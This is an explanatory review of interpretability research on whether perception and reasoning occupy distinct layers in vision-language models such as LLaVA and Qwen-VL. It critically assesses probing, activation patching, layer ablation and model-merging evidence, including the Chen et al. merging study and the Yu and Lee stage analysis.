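# Whether perception and reasoning occupy separate layers in vision-language models

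## Layers, image tokens and what a boundary would mean

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a description of a photograph or an answer to a question about a chart. Most combine a vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of vectors, with a language model, which generates an answer from those vectors and the words of the question. The language model consists of a few dozen processing steps, called layers, that run one after another.

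Answering a question about a picture seems to take two kinds of work. To tell whether a photograph shows more red cups than blue ones, a person has to find the cups, identify their colours and count them, then compare the two numbers. Researchers call extracting such facts perception, and combining them into an answer reasoning. A natural guess is that in vision-language models, perception happens in early layers and reasoning in later ones. Whether that is true, and whether the change comes at one layer or over many, matters to anyone who edits, compresses or monitors these models, because such work usually starts with choosing layers.

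The terms "perception" and "reasoning" are imprecise. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, tested four models on simple drawings. They treated "which side has more dots?" as a visual judgement, although it involves a comparison. Their harder Composite question asked which side of a partly hidden scene held more red circles. Without writing out any reasoning, the models averaged 87.2% to 91.4% on four kinds of single judgement, but only 58.6% on the Composite question, where guessing gives 50%. The models seem to recognise the parts of a scene more reliably than they combine them, though the crowded Composite scenes may also be harder to see. Experimenters choose where to draw the line between perception and reasoning, so two studies can classify the same layer differently.

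### From image to answer

*How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (Yu and Lee, 2025) uses the example of a photograph of a dog and the question of whether the image shows an animal. When LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model common in this research, receives this input, its vision encoder, CLIP, divides the image into a 24 by 24 grid of patches and produces one vector for each, 576 in all. The encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for the dog's ear also reflects some of the head around it. A small network called the connector then converts each vector to the length the language model uses, 4,096 numbers. The resulting vectors are the image tokens. The words of the question become text tokens of the same length, which follow the image tokens in a single sequence.

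That row passes through 32 layers, each with two components. Attention lets a token collect information from other tokens, with weights that depend on the input. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. After layer 32, the model converts only the last token's hidden state into a score for every entry in its vocabulary. "Yes" gets the highest score, so the model adds it to the end of the row and generates the next token the same way.

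A mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it, as Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) explain in *What's in the Image?*. When the image comes first, information can pass from the image to the question and from both to the answer, but not back. At every layer, the hidden states of the 576 image tokens are therefore the same whatever the user asks, and any processing that depends on the question has to take place in the text tokens. So an experiment limited to image tokens in such a model cannot show that the model handles two questions about one picture differently.

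### What the design fixes and what it leaves open

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, give the rule by which a hidden state changes from layer to layer. Leaving aside a rescaling step, it is:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ−1) is the hidden state that layer ℓ receives, a(ℓ) is what its attention adds, and m(ℓ) is what its MLP adds. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a running sum:

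h(ℓ) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)]

The hidden state at layer 20 is thus the original token embedding plus everything the first twenty layers added. Layer 3's addition is still in that sum unless a layer between 3 and 20 added its opposite.

This rule doesn't assign roles to layers. It has the same form at every depth, and only the trained weights differ. Training adjusts those weights based on the model's final text output and doesn't reward a layer for doing a particular job. The design allows layer 2 to compare two numbers and layer 28 to pick out a colour. For each fact, the only constraint is that a step that uses it must come after the step that supplies it. If a single fact is used once, perception comes before reasoning. But a question may need several facts, and the model could still be extracting one of them while it combines the others.

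Some recent models vary the design of their layers. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) reports that 18 of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-2B use a variant called linear attention, while every fourth layer uses full attention. This pattern repeats throughout the stack, so it does not reserve a region for perception or reasoning. Researchers compare models of different sizes by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers, but design differences like these are a reason for caution with that measure. *ReLoop-UME* recommends locating the stages separately in each model, since layers at the same relative depth may not have the same function in every model.

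Designers do fix one division, between the encoder and the language model, which comes before the language model's first layer. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, describe the intuition that goes with it, that the encoder perceives and the language model reasons. Taken literally, this would make all 32 layers of LLaVA's language model reasoning layers. But the encoder outputs 576 patch vectors, not a list of facts, and the language model still has to work out from those vectors whatever the question is about. How much of the perceiving happens in its layers is an empirical question.

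Some newer designs make the boundary between encoder and language model less clear. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes DeepStack, which takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers, so the encoder's output keeps arriving after the language model has started processing. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which entry point matters by recolouring one object in a photograph for some entry points and not for others. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers changed to the new colour when only the later entries received it, and 5% when only the first did. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, the first entry changed 65% to 74% of answers and the later ones changed none. The two designs differ in what they send to later entries, which may explain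 part of the contrast. Still, the results support Du and colleagues' conclusion that an entry's role "cannot be inferred from the architecture".

Gemma-4 12B has no separate encoder. A single linear projection turns patches of 48 by 48 pixels into image tokens. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, tested whether the model's early layers do the work of an encoder instead. Gemma places text before the image, so its image tokens could carry information from a caption. The hidden states of these tokens were nearly the same with and without a caption up to layer 12 of 48, and then diverged. On questions that need both an image and a sound recording, the model kept roughly its normal accuracy of 40.4% when the experimenters ran each input separately through the first 12 layers. Keeping the inputs separate for more layers lowered accuracy,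 eventually to the 25% expected from guessing. Training had produced something close to the division that other models have by design. However, this division is between processing the inputs separately and combining them, and the layers after the twelfth may well continue to extract visual facts.

### Four patterns that the layers could follow

If one could measure how much each layer matters for perception and for reasoning, the results might take any of four shapes.

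If a single boundary separates perception from reasoning, all layers up to it perceive and all later layers reason. Disabling an early layer should hurt every visual task, since reasoning from wrong facts also goes wrong, whereas disabling a late layer should hurt only the tasks that combine facts. Cutting off access to the image after the boundary should not hurt performance, and the boundary should stay at the same layer when the question changes.

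A series of narrow blocks would mean that several jobs each had their own short run of layers. One block might match the image to the wording of the question, and another might put the answer into the requested format. Perception could occupy more than one block, say one for reading text and another for locating objects. Importance would then jump at several depths. Researchers testing for a single boundary would still find one, but which block edge they found would depend on the test.

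If perception and reasoning occupy overlapping bands, each is concentrated in a range of layers, and the two ranges share some layers. Disabling a shared layer should impair both the model's recognition of facts in an image and its ability to combine facts given correctly in text. Reasoning may still become more important than perception at some depth, but the layers on either side of that depth would be much alike.

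If perception and reasoning are not ordered by depth, the layers important to each are scattered through the stack at about the same average depth, and running the layers in a different order should make little difference. Experiments on text-only language models make this possibility worth considering. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran the middle layers of Llama2-7B backwards and in random order, without retraining, and performance declined only gradually. It fell more on mathematical word problems than on common-sense questions, and the tolerance did not extend to the first and last few layers. Nor were the middle layers interchangeable, since performance soon fell to the level of guessing when they were all replaced with copies of the centre layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped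 neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy. Lad and colleagues still propose four successive stages of processing, so tolerance of rearrangement does not rule out at least a loose order by depth.

Lu and colleagues separately define the last layer in which perception dominates and the first layer in which reasoning dominates. They say the two sets of layers may overlap or may be separated by a transition zone in which neither role dominates. But they also require the last perception layer to come no later than the first reasoning layer, so the two sets can share at most one layer. Their definition therefore rules out a wide overlap before any model is tested.

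### An invented example with ten layers

The table below shows invented scores for two imaginary ten-layer models. Each score, from 0 to 10, represents how much disabling a layer lowers performance on a perception test or a reasoning test.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, colour task: perception | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
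| Model A, colour task: reasoning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Model B, colour task: perception | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B, colour task: reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Model B, chart task: perception | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B, chart task: reasoning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The crossing point is where the reasoning score overtakes the perception score, and the width of the overlap is the number of layers in which both scores are at least 3. On the colour task, both models cross between layers 5 and 6, but the overlap is zero layers wide in model A and six layers wide in model B, from layer 3 to layer 8. A paper that reported only "a boundary after layer 5" would miss this difference. The omission would do little harm for model A, where only 4 of the 46 points of perceptual importance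 (9%) lie beyond the boundary. In model B, 15 of 53 points (28%) do, so anyone who edited layers 6 to 10 believing that they handle only reasoning would also disturb perception.

When model B is given the chart task, the crossing point moves to between layers 7 and 8 and the overlap shrinks to three layers, although the model's weights haven't changed. Its bands are therefore task-dependent. Real models show related shifts. According to *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026), the hidden states of image tokens stabilize in the middle layers, and ending their processing early does little harm to single-token answers but much more to longer generated text.

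Both quantities also depend on how they are measured. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 reduces model B's overlap on the colour task from six layers to two. The problem is worse for the crossing point, because the two scores come from different tests and have no natural common scale. If a harder reasoning test doubled model B's reasoning scores on the colour task, the crossing point would move from between layers 5 and 6 to between layers 3 and 4, even though the model had not changed.

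### Four tools

No one can measure such scores directly in a model. Most of the evidence comes from four tools, and a result from one of them often supports a weaker conclusion than it appears to.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the hidden states of one layer while the model stays frozen. Yu and Lee trained 32 of them on LLaVA-1.5, one per layer, to name a dog's breed from the hidden state of the last token. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights and picks the label with the highest score. If it succeeds on new images, the layer holds information about the breed in a form that a linear rule can extract. Failure is weaker evidence, because the information may be in other tokens or in a form too complicated for the probe. Success can also mislead if the probe relies on something that only correlates with the right answer. Xu and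 colleagues checked for this with a second set of probes that had only question tokens, without an image. On partly hidden shapes, these probes still did better than chance because the list of possible answers in the question revealed part of the solution.

State replacement uses two images that differ in one detail that determines the answer. The researcher runs the model on both, copies the image-token states from one run (the donor) into the other at a chosen layer, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the answer shifts towards the donor's, the image tokens at that layer still carried the relevant information and later layers used it. This does not show that the information arose at that layer, because a hidden state is a running sum and replacing it exchanges the additions of all the layers up to that point. If the answer does not shift, replacing the image tokens at that layer no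 longer matters for this answer, often because the text tokens have already taken up the information they needed. A null result therefore does not show that the model ignores the image.

Any replacement disturbs the model somewhat, so Xu and colleagues also used control donors, which came from other image pairs but had the same correct answer as the receiving image. Their measure is the percentage of cases in which the matched donor moves the scores towards its own answer, minus the corresponding percentage for the control donor. It counts how often the scores move, so a small shift counts as much as a reversed answer.

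Attention knockout blocks chosen tokens from attending to others. Kaduri and colleagues do this by adding minus infinity to the relevant attention scores from a chosen layer onwards, which sets the attention weights to zero. If the answer gets worse, the model relied on a direct transfer between those tokens somewhere in the blocked layers. If the answer doesn't change, the model didn't need the direct transfer, but the information may have passed through other tokens. Kaduri and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B, a large model, to describe 80 images. When they blocked the generated words from attending to the image at all layers, the descriptions still named many of the original objects, with an agreement score of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the question tokens had picked up the image information and passed it on. When they instead blocked the question tokens from attending to the image,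 agreement fell to zero.

Layer skipping passes a layer's input on unchanged, so that h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1). A drop in performance shows that the rest of the model depends on what the layer adds. Part of the drop may occur only because later layers now receive an input unlike any they received in training. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this downstream breakage.

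A null result from skipping is harder to interpret, and here the relevant experiments come from text-only language models. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that after they disabled one attention layer, a later one contributed more and made up for part of the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that the later components switch on in response. Instead of deleting an important signal outright, they varied its strength λ step by step and measured what units further down contributed to the answer. Within the normal range of the signal, the contribution E followed a straight line:

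E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and γ measures how strongly the unit responds to it. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope opposes the signal even in the undisturbed model, so deleting the signal merely removes that opposition. On either account, the loss after skipping a layer can understate what the layer normally does. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, Llama2-7B performed much better without several of its middle layers than with copies of another layer in their place, which also suggests that a layer may do something distinct even if the model can work without it.

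### Why readable information need not be in use

Probes and interventions can disagree about the same layer. After the last layer, LLaVA computes its next word from the last token's hidden state alone, so the hidden states of the 576 image tokens have no further effect. If the image shows a dog, a probe could perhaps still find its breed in those states, but replacing them all with the states from a cat picture could not change the answer.

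Something similar can happen in later layers. Each layer adds to a running sum, so a fact used at layer 10 can remain in the hidden state at layer 25 when it is no longer needed. Each component also reads only part of the hidden state. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes how attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, and MLP neurons each read from particular subspaces, or certain directions among the thousands available. A probe may therefore find a direction that no later component uses.

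Xu and colleagues saw this gap in all four of their models, from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. In early and middle layers, matched donors moved the scores towards their own answers more often than control donors did. This advantage was less consistent at the last layer tested, yet some of the visual facts remained readable in late layers. A researcher with only the probe results might have concluded that perception continues deep into the stack, while one with only the replacement results would have concluded that it ends earlier. Neither method measures where the model first worked out the fact.

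Removing what the probe found is one way to connect the two kinds of evidence. Barez and colleagues describe the procedure for a fact with two values, where the probe amounts to a single direction w. The researcher subtracts the hidden state's component along w and lets the model continue. If the answers get worse, the model probably relied on that information, provided that the subtraction damaged nothing else. If they stay the same, the model may not have used the information, or it may have had a second copy elsewhere.

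## Exchanging weights between models

If two models have the same architecture and differ only in their training, researchers can copy a layer's weights from one model into the other and see which abilities appear or disappear. Probes, state replacement, attention knockout and layer skipping, by contrast, leave a model's trained weights unchanged.

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, used this idea on text models. They wanted to know where fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, puts a new skill. They copied the fine-tuned values of some weights into the original model and left the rest alone:

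grafted = γ × fine-tuned + (1 − γ) × original

Here γ is 1 for each copied weight and 0 for the others. In RoBERTa, a small language model, copying a well-chosen 0.01% of the weights recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. This worked for models trained with SGD, a standard training algorithm. With AdamW, another standard algorithm, no set that small recovered as much accuracy unless training also penalised changes to the weights. How concentrated a skill looks can therefore depend on how training spread its changes across the weights.

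*Bring Reason to Vision* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) brought weight exchange to vision-language models. It concluded that perception sits mostly in the early layers and reasoning in the middle-to-late ones, and that the two "can be largely disentangled". Several later papers on improving these models cite that conclusion or start from a similar one.

### Merging LLaVA with a mathematics model

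Chen and colleagues worked mainly with LLaVA-NeXT-8B, whose language model is a version of LLaMA-3-8B that its developers trained further on images and text. Dart-Prop is another descendant of LLaMA-3-8B, trained on written mathematics problems. Subtracting the original weights from those of a descendant gives its task vector, a record of everything the extra training changed:

τ(vlm) = θ(vlm) − θ(base)

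τ(reason) = θ(reason) − θ(base)

Model merging adds both changes to the original model, each scaled down. No further training takes place. With the weights that Chen and colleagues chose, the merged language model is:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + 0.9 τ(vlm) + 0.1 τ(reason)

Because 0.9 and 0.1 add to 1, the base weights cancel, and the formula reduces to 0.9 θ(vlm) + 0.1 θ(reason). Each weight in the merged language model is a weighted average, 90% LLaVA and 10% Dart-Prop. The merge leaves the vision encoder and connector unchanged.

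The table gives accuracy in percent on two collections of mathematical questions with images. MathVista also contains general questions about pictures.

| Questions | LLaVA | Merged with Dart-Prop |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista, mathematical | 25.4 | 28.9 |
| MathVista, general | 51.7 | 48.7 |
| MathVista, all | 37.4 | 38.0 |
| MathVerse, all | 20.1 | 23.7 |
| MathVerse, most information in the text | 25.9 | 30.7 |
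| MathVerse, question shown only in the image | 16.0 | 17.4 |

Scores rose on mathematics questions and fell on general ones, so the overall MathVista score barely changed. Chen and colleagues chose 0.9 after trying 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 on MathVista itself, which probably inflates the MathVista result a little. But they did not tune on MathVerse, and the gain there is just as large and statistically significant.

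The effect is weaker in other models. Merging Qwen2-VL-7B with a mathematics model lowered its score on MathVista's mathematical questions from 54.1 to 53.5, and adding Dart-Prop to Idefics2-8B lowered that model's score from 47.4 to 46.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models had already seen a lot of mathematical text. Their layer-by-layer analysis covers only LLaVA, which had unusually large room for improvement.

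### Three ways of replacing a layer's weights

To find out which layers do what, Chen and colleagues replaced the weights of either the MLP or the attention component layer by layer, measuring accuracy on MathVista after each replacement. They took the replacement weights from three sources and used one of them on both LLaVA and the merged model.

| Model tested | Replacement weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
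| LLaVA | LLaMA's, which undoes the visual training | General accuracy falls most at early layers; mathematical accuracy rises |
| Merged model | LLaVA's, which undoes the merge | Mathematical accuracy falls more at later layers |
| LLaVA | The uniform value 1/N | Early-to-middle layers matter most, with drops of about 25 points on general and 10 on mathematical questions |
| Merged model | The uniform value 1/N | Mathematical accuracy falls more than in LLaVA, at nearly all layers |

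The paper does not make clear where the reasoning region begins. The main text describes "the later five or more layers" as crucial for mathematics, but the caption of the corresponding figure reports a significant drop from layer 5 onwards. In a 32-layer model, five layers are less than a sixth of the stack, while layer 5 onwards is nearly all of it. The abstract's "middle-to-late" falls somewhere between the two. Anyone who wanted to edit only the reasoning layers would choose very different layers depending on which description they followed.

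### Undoing training shows only what the training added

Putting LLaMA's weights back into a layer of LLaVA removes only τ(vlm) at that layer, so the layer keeps whatever abilities it had in LLaMA. This may not matter much for perception, since LLaMA had never received an image and must have learned to use image tokens during the visual training. But that training may have relied on abilities LLaMA already had, such as comparing two quantities, and the replacement would leave those in place.

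The limitation is more serious for reasoning. LLaVA answered 25.4% of the mathematical questions correctly before the merge and 28.9% after it. Undoing the merge layer by layer can show which layers account for the 3.5-point gain, but it shows little about which layers produced the original 25.4%.

Experiments on text models suggest that the missing part is important. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed the weights of one layer at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Zeroing layer 15 or 18 in Llama, or layer 23 in Qwen, cut mathematical accuracy by 60% to 80%. The critical layers were largely the same in the base model and in versions with three kinds of later training, including training for reasoning. If layer 15 does much the same work in two related models, exchanging its weights between them may change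 almost nothing, even though both models need it for mathematics.

Undoing the merge also does more than take out mathematics. Subtracting LLaVA's weights from the merged weights gives:

θ(merged) − θ(vlm) = 0.1 τ(reason) − 0.1 τ(vlm)

So restoring a layer removes a tenth of Dart-Prop's training and, at the same time, returns the tenth of LLaVA's visual training that the merge had taken away. A change in accuracy could come from either. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, describe a related problem. The difference between a reasoning model R and a vision-language model V includes whatever already separated V from B, the model from which R's reasoning training started:

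R − V = (B − V) + (R − B)

Only R − B comes from the reasoning training. Ji and colleagues tested the other part alone by moving Qwen3-VL-8B 5% of the way towards B, and its MathVista score fell only slightly, from 75.0 to 74.7. Nobody has reported the same test for each layer of LLaVA.

The layer-by-layer results also rest on few answers. MathVista has 1,000 questions, and the accuracies above imply that about 540 of them are mathematical, so a gain of 3.5 points is about 19 extra correct answers. Undoing the merge divides the credit for those answers among 64 components, an MLP and an attention block in each of 32 layers. With 540 questions and an accuracy near 27%, the standard error of a single score is about 1.9 points. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the noise, but differences between neighbouring layers still deserve little trust. Chen and colleagues report significance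 tests only for whole merged models.

The merge may have added a habit of working in steps rather than reasoning in general. After merging, LLaVA wrote much longer answers to geometry and algebra questions, and accuracy rose most on the kinds of question where answers lengthened most. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the merge transferred chain of thought, the practice of writing out intermediate steps before the answer. If so, the merged model may have acquired this habit in its later layers, but it could still carry out the individual steps, such as adding two numbers read from a chart, in any of its layers.

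Accuracy on mathematical questions rose consistently as Chen and colleagues undid the visual training by replacing the model's weights with LLaMA's. They infer that this training had improved perception but weakened reasoning. The rise fits poorly with separate layers for the two abilities, because if the early layers only handled perception, undoing their visual training should make pictures harder to read and so lower the mathematical scores. The higher scores suggest that some layers served both purposes, and that training them for one had weakened the other.

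### Disabling a layer

Replacing a layer's weights with 1/N, where N is the first dimension of the weight matrix, comes closest to measuring the layer's whole contribution, because it removes both the old ability and the new one. Each output of the matrix is then the sum of the inputs divided by N, so all the outputs are equal, and the MLP or attention component adds the same number to every entry of a token's hidden state. Skipping the component would add nothing, so part of the 25-point drop may come from this addition disrupting later layers.

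In unmerged LLaVA, the early-to-middle layers were the most important for both kinds of question. Chen and colleagues find this natural, since a model has to read a diagram correctly before it can calculate anything from it. They also report that replacing the later layers did less harm. These results are consistent with perception happening in early layers, but they are not evidence that reasoning happens in late ones. If late layers did the reasoning in LLaVA, disabling them should have hurt mathematics in particular. The evidence for late reasoning comes from undoing the merge, and so from the 3.5 points that unmerged LLaVA lacked.

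A large drop at an early layer is not specific to perception, either, since Nepal and colleagues found that text models stopped producing coherent text when they lost their first layers. It is also doubtful that mathematics depends only on late layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing early or middle layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B moderately lowers its accuracy on text-only mathematics problems. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) find text reasoning concentrated in late layers, but they present their division of the model into thirds as a rough frame of reference rather than exact boundaries.

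The drops of 25 and 10 points are also closer in size relative to LLaVA's starting scores. The model began at 51.7% on general questions and 25.4% on mathematical ones, so it lost about 48% of its correct general answers and 39% of its correct mathematical ones. Chen and colleagues point out that a model with a low starting score has fewer points to lose.

The same effect makes it harder to interpret their finding that nearly all layers contribute to mathematics after merging. Suppose that disabling some layer reduces either model to 16% on mathematical questions. LLaVA then loses 9.4 points and the merged model loses 12.9, although the layer's role need not have changed. At layers that LLaVA could lose without harm, a larger drop in the merged model needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that long worked answers are fragile, since an error at any step can make the result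 wrong. Chen and colleagues think that the merge brought reasoning into all the layers. If they are right, reasoning in the merged model is not confined to the later layers, and changing the early layers would affect it too.

### What the two kinds of question measure

Chen and colleagues assume that general questions test perception and the recall of knowledge, and that mathematical questions test perception and reasoning. Both kinds of question test perception, so the gap between the two scores cannot isolate it. A drop in the general score also does not necessarily mean that perception has been damaged. A model asked which of two famous buildings in a photograph is older has to recognise them and remember when they were built. If it fails after a layer is disabled, it may still recognise the buildings but no longer recall the dates.

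In their introduction, Chen and colleagues assign both perception and world knowledge to the early layers. They also suspect that the merged model did worse on general questions because it lost a little world knowledge. A better test would use questions that need no outside knowledge, along with versions of the mathematical questions that state in words everything the image shows. A layer that mattered for the original mathematical questions but not for the worded versions would be a much stronger candidate for perception.

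### Later merging methods

If perception and reasoning occupied different layers, merging only the reasoning layers should improve mathematics without damaging perception. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?*, found some support for this with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Adding a mathematics model's task vector at every layer lowered the MathVerse score from 11.3 to 9.8. Nearly all of the loss came from questions shown only in the image, where accuracy fell from 9.1% to 0.9%. When they merged only selected components, the overall score rose to 13.4. Most of those components were MLPs in layers 17 to 31, with a few others in layers 3 and 4. However, Hu and colleagues selected components whose changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, which does not directly measure what a component does. They also compared the result with merging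 everything, not with merging an equal number of other components.

*Training-Free Reasoning and Reflection in MLLMs* (Wei and Chen, 2025) applies this division by giving the reasoning model more influence in deeper layers. The 15-billion-parameter model improved from 53.2 to 61.3 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, but fell from 67.6 to 55.4 on MathVista. The 8-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Favouring the visual model in early layers evidently did not preserve every ability that MathVista requires.

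*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that, in text models, the layers where a standard causal method locates a fact do not indicate which MLP layer is best to edit to replace that fact. Similarly, a successful merge in late layers might show where a model's weights can be changed without breaking it, rather than where it reasons.

Whole layers may be the wrong unit anyway. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *FRISM*, argue that "a layer is not the atomic unit of model capability". They use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix of weight changes as a sum of simple parts:

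Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in the layer's input, v, and writes to one direction in its output, u, with strength σ. Huang and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reasoning model and used a short training run to set how much of the change to admit, while keeping the model's answers to ordinary visual questions close to the original. The average over six reasoning tests rose from 47.4 to 47.9 with one adjustable setting per layer, and to 49.4 with a separate setting for each part. Average perception scores stayed level in the second case. This suggests that useful and harmful changes occur within the same layer, although the finer method also has many more settings and so more freedom to find a good combination.

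Ji and colleagues found something similar in LLaVA-NeXT-8B, the model that Chen and colleagues analysed. Plain merging with a reasoning model raised its overall MathVista score from 37.4 to 39.1. Keeping only the strongest direction of the reasoning update in each weight matrix, rescaled to the size of the full update, raised it to 42.2. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the same procedure with random directions made the model slightly worse than it was before merging, so the choice of direction mattered. Ji and colleagues do not claim that the strongest direction carries reasoning itself. It may also improve perception or the way the model writes its answers.

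## Rewording the question to find stages

Yu and Lee changed the question about an image instead of exchanging weights, and recorded at which layers the change mattered. They concluded that the layers form four stages, from taking in the image to wording the answer.

Yu and Lee use photographs of dogs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and ask the model whether each one shows an animal, yes or no. At every layer, they train a linear probe to predict the dog's breed from the last token's hidden state. They chose breeds because telling animals from other things would be so easy that a probe might keep succeeding even after the hidden state had changed considerably. They used the same question for every photograph so that the wording could not reveal the breed to the probe.

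Yu and Lee then tested the same probes, without retraining, on other photographs of the same breeds with an altered question. They counted a photograph only if the model answered both the original and the altered question as expected, so wrong answers by the model would not explain a drop in probe accuracy. Changing the question does not change the dog's breed, so any drop must come from the new question's effect on the hidden state.

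### Synonyms, planes and digits

Yu and Lee altered the question in three ways.

| Change | Example | Expected answer | What it should reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "show" becomes "feature", or "image" becomes "picture" | Yes | Layers that match the image to the words of the question |
| Concept | "animal" becomes "plane" | No | Layers whose hidden state depends on the decision |
| Answer format | yes/no becomes 1/0 | 1 | Where the decision is ready, and where the model starts putting it into words |

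Replacing a word in the question with a synonym changes neither the task nor the answer. If a layer's probe still performs worse, Yu and Lee infer that the layer is combining visual information with the question's specific wording.

Asking about a plane instead of an animal reverses the answer, so layers that hold the decision should change. But it also changes which object the model has to detect in the photograph, so a drop in accuracy could come from either difference. Changing the answer format keeps the object and the decision the same, and only the written answer changes, from "yes" to "1". A layer that holds only the decision should then be much the same under both formats, but a layer that prepares the written answer should differ.

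### The curves in LLaVA-1.5

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, altering the question hardly affects the probes at layers 1 to 4. Yu and Lee call this stage visual grounding, because the last token seems to be collecting image information that does not yet depend on the question. Wording starts to matter at layer 5, and at layer 13, replacing "show" with "feature" lowers probe accuracy by about 40%.

The curves separate at around layer 14. With synonyms, accuracy recovers nearly to its level for the original question, but with "plane" it stays low to the end. With the 1/0 format, accuracy first changes much as it does with synonyms, then rises from layer 12 to layer 15 and falls again. Yu and Lee suggest that it rises because the model is reaching the same decision in both formats, and falls because the model is preparing different words. They therefore assign layers 5 to 11 to lexical integration, layers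 12 to 15 to semantic reasoning, and layers 16 onwards to answer formatting.

Elsewhere, however, the paper ends lexical integration at layer 13, which places layers 12 and 13 in two stages at once. This is not just a numbering error, because the 40% drop after a single changed verb occurs at layer 13, which the summary assigns to reasoning, where wording should no longer matter. Yet accuracy with the 1/0 format is already rising from layer 12. Overlapping bands explain why the curves turn at different layers more easily than a sharp boundary does.

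A rise followed by a fall does not require a reasoning stage either. In the invented numbers below, the effect of new wording shrinks in deeper layers while the effect of a new answer format grows.

| Layer | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to new wording | 40 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Accuracy lost to new answer format | 0 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Total loss | 40 | 35 | 25 | 35 | 45 |

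Accuracy peaks at layer 15 because the total loss is smallest there, although nothing special happens at that layer. Yu and Lee's curve for the 1/0 format could arise in the same way.

### How far the base language model matters

Yu and Lee repeated the experiment on LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which splits images into about four times as many tokens as LLaVA-1.5, had more varied visual training, and uses LLaMA-3 instead of Vicuna, an older related model. The curves were very similar. Accuracy with the 1/0 format peaked at layers 10 to 15, and its later fall was more pronounced than in LLaVA-1.5. Chen and colleagues, by exchanging weights, placed mathematical reasoning in the middle-to-late layers of this same model. The two results are compatible because the word "reasoning" covers very different tasks here, deciding whether a photograph shows an animal and solving a geometry problem.

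Qwen2-VL-7B, built on a different base language model, produced the same sequence of stages at different depths.

| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 1–4 | 1 |
| Lexical integration | 5–11, or 5–13 | 2–10 |
| Semantic reasoning | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Answer formatting | 16–32 | 21–28 |

Reasoning starts at nearly the same relative depth in both models, 38% in LLaVA-1.5 and 36% in Qwen2-VL, but it ends at 47% in LLaVA-1.5 and 71% in Qwen2-VL. Someone editing Qwen2-VL who applied LLaVA-1.5's layer numbers would treat layers 16 to 20 as formatting layers, although according to Yu and Lee those layers still help determine the answer.

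Yu and Lee conclude from these three models that the architecture of the base language model determines where the stages fall, and that image tokenization, visual training data and pretraining text matter little. The comparison cannot support so specific a conclusion, because Qwen2-VL also differs from LLaVA-1.5 in its visual training data and in how it handles image resolution. The differences Yu and Lee name between the base models also include the tokenizer and the pretraining text, which are not part of the transformer's architecture.

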